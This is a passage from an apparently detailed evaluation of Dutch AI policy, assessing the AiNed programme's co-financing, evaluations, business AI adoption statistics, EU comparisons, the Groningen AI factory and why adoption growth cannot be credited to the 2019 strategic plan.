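
Under the fund's procedure, the ministry submits any change that affects a project's goals to the committee as a "significant change". The committee handled only one in 2025, for the quantum programme. The Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat's *Aanvullende advisering Nationaal Groeifondsprojecten (inclusief reactie kabinet) zomer 2026* (2026) covers four more, but not AiNed's.

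One of the four, a programme for battery-powered inland ships called Zero Emission Services, wanted to lower its target from 45 ships in 2026 to an effort to reach 10 in 2028. The committee advised against this, and the cabinet followed its advice. The ministry may have treated AiNed differently because training is only one part of AiNed, while ships were the whole point of Zero Emission Services. But dropping a numerical target is in one respect a bigger change than lowering it, and AiNed's change deserved the same scrutiny.

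### Did other parties pay their share?

The 2022 application projected €1.27 from other parties for every euro of grant. At the end of 2025, recipients had pledged €76.9 million of their own against €93.6 million in committed grants, or €0.82 per euro. That is also below the €1.02 implied by the original 2021 request.

The ratio has also fallen from €0.98 at the end of 2024, because the grants added during 2025 brought in about €0.57 per euro.

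The two ratios may not measure the same thing, though, because the application covered the whole programme, while the later figure covers only the grants made so far. The ratio also depends heavily on who receives the grants. At the end of 2024, SMEs were contributing almost €2 for each euro they received, and universities about €1.24. The coordinating foundation lowered the average. If it contributed nothing, which is likely but not certain, the other recipients were contributing about €1.56 per euro received.

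The ratio also depends on whose money is counted. "Other parties" in the application could include public bodies and the EU. Adding the €178.1 million in other subsidies raises the ratio to €2.72, more than double what the applicants foresaw. AiNed has therefore either fallen well short of its promise or far exceeded it, depending on a figure that nobody has explained. The lower ratio, which excludes these subsidies, better indicates how much of their own money companies and institutions are willing to risk.

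To reach €1.27 per euro of grant on the full €189 million from own contributions alone, the remaining grants would have to bring in about €1.71 per euro. This is possible on paper, because under the 2021 plan other parties were to pay 65% of the cost of the InnovationLabs, or €1.86 per euro of grant. ELSA labs were to bring in only €0.67, so the result depends largely on which instruments get the rest of the money.

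The committee also reports that private parties had actually contributed €55.7 million by the end of 2025. Universities had pledged €22 million by the end of 2024. If that pledge still stood a year later, at most €54.9 million of the €76.9 million could have come from others, which is less than the reported private contribution. Either "private" includes universities here, or the two figures come from different counts.

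The conditions on the EU recovery fund's €60 million are easier to check. The European Commission expects four research and development grants, which are probably AiNed's four InnovationLabs, and six learning communities. AiNed had funded five learning communities by early 2026, so one more from the second round would be enough if it comes in time for the recovery fund, which closes at the end of 2026. The six may also be a separate set, since the Commission's title for the investment includes "Applied AI Learning Communities" alongside AiNed. The Commission's summary gives no number for fellowships.

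### Evaluations still to come

AiNed does not appear to have a published mid-term review of its own, although the National Growth Fund expects one from many of its projects. The research firm Dialogic began an interim evaluation of the whole fund in March 2026, with a final report due in the autumn. According to its *Midterm evaluation National Growth Fund* (2026), Dialogic is combining existing interim evaluations of 18 of the 48 projects that ministries run, but it does not name the 18. It is doing new research only on the two projects that the fund subsidises directly, which concern green steel and charging stations for electric trucks. Even if AiNed is among the 18, Dialogic will rely on earlier evaluators' findings about it.

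## Did Dutch AI capacity grow as the 2019 plan expected?

Dutch companies use far more AI than they did in 2019, but most of the increase comes from text and image tools that the cabinet did not foresee. Nobody appears to have repeated SAPAI's counts of start-ups, research and talent, so there is no good way to tell whether these grew as intended. Computing power should increase greatly when a new supercomputer opens in Groningen, which the cabinet does not expect before the end of 2027.

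### Business use

The cabinet wanted a sharp rise in AI use among SMEs. The closest thing to a baseline comes from a yearly survey of about 11,000 firms. CBS added questions on AI to the survey from reporting year 2019, according to its *inventarisatie beschikbare ai indicatoren* (2024).

CBS's *Use of AI technology by Dutch companies* reports that 9.9% of firms with ten or more employees used AI in 2020, 13.1% in 2021 and 22.7% in 2024. The 2021 figure is the safer starting point for comparison because CBS changed its list of technologies that year. According to CBS's *Questions concerning AI in the 'use of ICT by companies' survey*, the 2020 questionnaire had no questions about text generation, text mining or image recognition.

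These additions account for most of the growth. Four technologies have been on the list every year: machine learning, robots and autonomous vehicles, software that automates office routines, and speech recognition. The share of firms using at least one of these four rose only from 10.7% in 2021 to 12.9% in 2024. Machine learning rose from 5.8% to 6.3%, a change within the margin of error. Over the same three years, text generation rose from 2.2% to 12.3% and text mining from 3.9% to 13.5%.

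CBS's *Companies using AI above all for marketing or sales* shows that small firms use AI much less than large ones. This series also covers firms with fewer than ten workers, which lowers the overall share of firms using AI.

| People working at the firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 (provisional) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–9 | 7% | 11% | 14% |
| 10–49 | 11% | 19% | 27% |
| 50–249 | 20% | 31% | 45% |
| 250 or more | 42% | 53% | 66% |
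| All firms with 2 or more | 8% | 13% | 17% |

CBS later revised the share of firms using AI in 2025 to 18%. The share rose to 41% in 2026, according to the provisional figures in CBS's *AI-gebruik bedrijven ruim verdubbeld, sterkste toename in mkb* (2026). It reached 89% among firms with 250 or more workers, but the increase was strongest among SMEs. From 2025 to 2026, the share of firms using AI to generate text rose from 8% to 28%, the share using it to generate images, video or sound rose from 8% to 24%, and the share using machine learning rose from 4% to 9%.

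This is the sharp rise in AI use that the cabinet wanted. It is less clear how much has changed inside these firms, because a company counts as a user whether it runs its factory planning on AI or has one employee who drafts advertisements with it. Marketing and sales are the most common uses.

Firms also mostly buy their AI. In 2024, 55.6% of AI users used commercial software without modifying it, up from 49.8% in 2021, while the share with AI developed by their own staff fell from 28.1% to 19.5%. Because the number of AI users grew so much, in-house developers still rose from about 3.7% to 4.4% of all firms with ten or more employees. Users of unmodified commercial software rose from about 6.5% to 12.6% of the same group. The use of AI therefore grew much more than its development, which met only half of the cabinet's aim, as it had also feared dependence on foreign suppliers.

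The four fields that AiNed chose did not lead in AI use in 2024. The rate was 22.6% in energy, water and waste management, 18.4% in health and social work, 18% in manufacturing and 11% in transport and storage, compared with 58% in information and communication. That left plenty of room for improvement, which is an argument for choosing these fields. But software firms and consultancies drive up the national average, so it is a poor measure of whether AiNed's approach works in a hospital or a port.

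### Compared with the rest of the EU

Dutch firms were more likely than the average EU firm to use AI before AiNed began, and their relative lead was about the same in 2024. The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies* reported from Eurostat figures that 7.7% of EU firms with ten or more employees used AI in 2021. The Dutch share was 13.1%. By 2024 the EU average was 13.5% and Eurostat's figure for the Netherlands was 23.1%. The Dutch share was about 1.7 times the EU average in both years.

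In 2024 the Netherlands ranked sixth in the EU for the share of firms using AI, behind Denmark, Sweden, Belgium, Finland and Luxembourg. The Dutch share was 23.1%, 4.5 points below Denmark's 27.6%. In 2025 the share reached 42% in Denmark, 37.8% in Finland and 35% in Sweden, while the EU average was 20%. The Dutch figures by firm size imply roughly 30% for firms with ten or more employees that year. If that is right, the Netherlands was still well above the EU average but had fallen further behind the leaders.

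### Start-ups, research and talent

No later count of AI start-ups appears to use the same definition as the 2018 count in SAPAI, and repeating that count would now be difficult. In 2018 "AI-driven" described a fairly small group of firms, but many software start-ups now build on another company's language model. Counting all of them would show enormous growth, mostly because the term now covers more kinds of firms.

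There is also no later figure for the Dutch share of the world's AI publications that is comparable with SAPAI's baseline. A further fall in that share would not mean that Dutch research had shrunk, since the share also depends on how much China and the United States publish. The Ministerie van Economische Zaken (2025) wrote that the country should keep its "strong international position" in AI research, but gave no figures for that position.

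The Netherlands has had good AI research groups all along, but a national AI centre, one of the plan's research ambitions, still needed funding in 2025. The plan expected the NL AIC to propose an AI knowledge centre of European standing by the end of 2019. In *Rapport Wennink* (2025), Peter Wennink, the former chief executive of the chip-machine maker ASML, advised the government on economic growth. The report's annex of project proposals includes a Dutch institute in ELLIS, a European network of AI research centres. The institute would be a national AI research centre that combines top science with entrepreneurship, which is close to what the cabinet had in mind in 2019.

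The available figures on talent are too general to show whether AI capacity grew. The Netherlands produces 15.4 graduates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics per 1,000 residents in their twenties, against a European average of 23, according to Computer Weekly's *The Netherlands faces €12bn R&D investment gap as productivity stagnates*. This suggests that specialists are still in short supply, but it does not measure AI skills or show a change since 2019. There also seems to be no count of AI researchers to check against the coalition's target of 400 extra.

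### Computing power

SURF opened Snellius, the €18 million national supercomputer, in 2021. The Groningen "AI factory" is a much larger project, with a budget of €202.6 million. That budget covers both a supercomputer designed for AI and a centre where experts help people use it, so the two amounts are not exactly comparable.

| Source of money for Groningen | Amount |
|---|---|
| EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing partnership | €71.7m |
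| Six ministries | €70.9m |
| Groningen and northern Drenthe | €60m |

The economics ministry provides €31 million of the national money and the defence ministry €30 million. The education ministry, which paid for the 2019 supercomputer, contributes just under €4 million. The regional money comes from Nij Begun, the programme for the area damaged by gas extraction.

In December 2025 the government was still finalising the grant to the consortium, which includes SURF, TNO and the NL AIC's successor, AIC4NL. It planned to open the expertise centre in April 2026 and the supercomputer in late 2027 or early 2028, depending on EuroHPC's tender. Until the supercomputer opens, users can apply for time on machines in other member states. Seven years after SAPAI, the main increase in public computing power for AI is funded but not yet running.

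It is also hard to call this a forefront position in Europe. EuroHPC selected Groningen in October 2025, in its third round, after choosing thirteen other AI factories. The EU is now planning "gigafactories", far larger and mostly private data centres for training and running the most advanced models. As of December 2025 the Dutch cabinet had reserved no money for one. The research firm Ecorys, which studied gigafactories for the economics ministry, found that the main advantage of a single large site would be for training such models, which no Dutch company was able to do. Smaller sites would be enough for running existing models. Ecorys also pointed to high costs and the overloaded power grid.

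### Language models and the missing revisions

SAPAI mentions chatbots and translation software, but nothing in it suggests the cabinet expected one model to write, translate, summarise and program, or people with no technical training to use it every day. Hardly any government expected this in 2019, but the failure to update the plan afterwards is harder to excuse.

The cabinet promised to revise SAPAI every year and to inform parliament of progress through its general digitalisation strategy. It may have kept the second promise, but there is no sign of a revised SAPAI. In November 2025 the foreign minister sent parliament *Fiche* (van Weel, 2025), a paper on the EU's plan for AI adoption. *Fiche* lists eight documents that together describe Dutch AI policy. The first is the 2019 plan, still in its original version, and the later ones cover digital autonomy, key technologies and generative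 AI, among other subjects. The government had added new policy in these later documents, but nobody had added the missing numbers to the 2019 plan's eleven goals.

Van Weel also wrote that the cabinet, which had resigned and was serving as a caretaker, could not decide on recalibrating national AI policy. It left that decision to the next cabinet.

In late 2023, TNO, SURF and the Netherlands Forensic Institute announced GPT-NL, a Dutch language model built on lawfully obtained data, with €13.5 million from the economics ministry. The project gives Dutch organisations a chance to learn how to build such a model and to control what goes into it, but its budget was too small for it to compete with the best American or Chinese models. In January 2024, the cabinet published a government-wide vision on generative AI, covering its uses and its risks to public values.

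### Government use and public values

SAPAI's goal of protecting public values and human rights came too late for the victims of the childcare benefits scandal. The Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and made many of them repay large sums. From 2013 it used a self-learning model to select applications for extra checks, and for years the model used nationality as a risk factor. The cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021. AI was only part of the cause, as strict repayment rules and officials who ignored complaints caused much of the harm. But the scandal changed the Dutch debate about AI because the harm had come from the government's own use of algorithms rather than from a foreign platform.

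The cabinet had also commissioned advice from the WRR. In *Opgave AI* (Mission AI), published in November 2021, the council compared AI to electricity and the combustion engine, as a technology that changes all of society over decades. It argued that, besides funding innovation and writing ethical guidelines, the government should, among other things, correct exaggerated ideas about AI, involve citizens' groups and build up the organisations and rules that the technology needs.

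In December 2022 the government opened a public register in which public bodies can describe the algorithms they use. When the Netherlands Court of Audit surveyed central government in 2024, it counted 433 AI systems, of which only 5% were in the register. The organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of the systems they were using. Five years after SAPAI, ministries and agencies were thus often using AI without the checks that the plan's third track was supposed to encourage. There is no comparable count from 2019, so we cannot tell from the Court's figure how fast government use has grown.

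### The rankings

Oxford Insights, a British consultancy, publishes the best-known index of AI readiness. It scores governments on about 40 indicators, grouped under government, the technology sector, and data and infrastructure, and averages the results. The Netherlands ranked 14th in 2019, fifth in 2021 and seventh in 2024, but the 2019 rank is not comparable with the later two because Oxford Insights rebuilt the index in 2020.

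It scores, among other things, whether a country has a national AI strategy, so publishing SAPAI would have raised the Dutch score even if the ministries had carried out none of the plan. Another ranking, Tortoise Media's Global AI Index, looks at investment, innovation and implementation. A country with an active government but little venture capital is likely to do better in the first index than in the second.

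In its 2025 report, the Adviescommissie Nationaal Groeifonds gives AiNed's intended long-term effect as keeping or improving the Dutch position in "the AI-readiness index", without naming the publisher. The commission also notes that international AI rankings do not correspond directly to AiNed's own indicators, and calls this a continuing challenge. Because a country's rank also depends on how other countries perform, the Netherlands could fail to rise even if AiNed met all its targets, or rise even if AiNed missed them. The programme therefore has little influence over whether it achieves its long-term aim, and its own indicators do not measure this.

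### Strong ecosystem or falling behind?

In November 2025 more than 50 entrepreneurs, researchers and other specialists presented the AI Delta plan to the economics ministry. They warned that the Netherlands risked falling behind the United States and China and becoming dependent on foreign technology, Dutch News reported in *Experts call for billion-euro AI plan to keep NL competitive*. They asked for several billion euros of investment a year, a special economic zone with temporary exemptions from rules, and two new national institutes. One of these, modelled on the American defence research agency DARPA, would fund high-risk research.

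Wennink's advice was similar. Its annex contains 51 proposals with a total investment potential of €126 billion, most of it private, though this covers energy, defence and biotechnology as well as digital technology. One proposal is DeltaAI, a lab that would need €500 million for its first six years, more than two and a half times AiNed's whole grant. It would develop specialised systems for companies and public bodies on top of existing models, rather than build a rival to ChatGPT or Gemini.

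The cabinet sounded more confident when Van Weel presented AiNed, the seven regional AI hubs and AIC4NL as parts of a policy for a "strong AI ecosystem". But he described this ecosystem as something the cabinet was working towards and gave no evidence that it already existed. The economics ministry cited Wennink and the AI Delta plan when it argued for more computing power. It quoted Wennink's figures that the EU has 5% of the world's advanced computing power and the United States 74%.

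Much of the disagreement comes from which countries the Netherlands is compared with. It does well compared with the average EU country, at least in using AI, but it has little computing power and venture capital compared with the United States, and no company that can train a leading model. The critics are right about this gap, but that doesn't mean the Netherlands should spend billions a year to close it, and many of them work in the sector that would receive the money. The cabinet's suggestion to Brussels was more modest and probably more realistic. Because Europe cannot lead in every kind of advanced AI, the cabinet suggested that it pick niches where it is already good or where depending on others would be too risky.

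Wennink's view has had more influence on later policy. The coalition agreement of Rob Jetten's new cabinet builds on Wennink's report and makes digitalisation and AI one of its priorities. The Adviescommissie Nationaal Groeifonds now also wants AiNed to focus its instruments more sharply on creating a national AI industry. This differs from helping SMEs adopt AI, and AiNed would have to do it with the half of its budget not yet committed.

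### Why the growth cannot be credited to the plan

AI use has risen quickly in countries that had neither SAPAI nor AiNed. In Germany, the share of firms with ten or more employees using AI rose from 26% in 2025 to 37% in 2026, according to Destatis' *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz* (2026). In Latvia, which started much lower, it rose by about half over the same period, to 18.5%, according to Centrālā statistikas pārvalde's *Uzņēmumos pieaug mākslīgā intelekta izmantošana* (2026). A large part of the Dutch increase would therefore probably have happened without SAPAI and AiNed. The comparison does not prove that policy is useless, because these countries have AI policies of their own.

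The Dutch rise from 18% to 41% was steeper than either of these, but it includes firms with two to nine workers, which started from a low level and can adopt a chatbot quickly. Up to 2024, the period when the figures are properly comparable, Dutch adoption grew at almost exactly the same rate as the EU average.

The timing also makes AiNed an unlikely cause of the growth in AI adoption. Among firms with ten or more employees, adoption was 13.1% in 2021 and 14% in 2023, two years into the programme. It rose sharply in 2024, once ChatGPT and similar products had become widely available, and the growth was in text tools. AiNed's labs and learning communities were still waiting for their grants then, and even at the end of 2025 far too few SMEs were taking part to affect the national percentage. AiNed may have reached more firms indirectly, through its hubs and conferences, but nobody has measured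 this.

AiNed rejected most of the applicants for its labs and learning communities. An evaluator could get better evidence by checking whether the companies behind the best rejected proposals adopted AI later, or used it less well, than those that received money. The results would be rough because only nine proposals won, and the winners presumably had better plans to begin with. MIT-AI supports many more firms and would allow a stronger test if its rejected applicants were similar enough to those firms.
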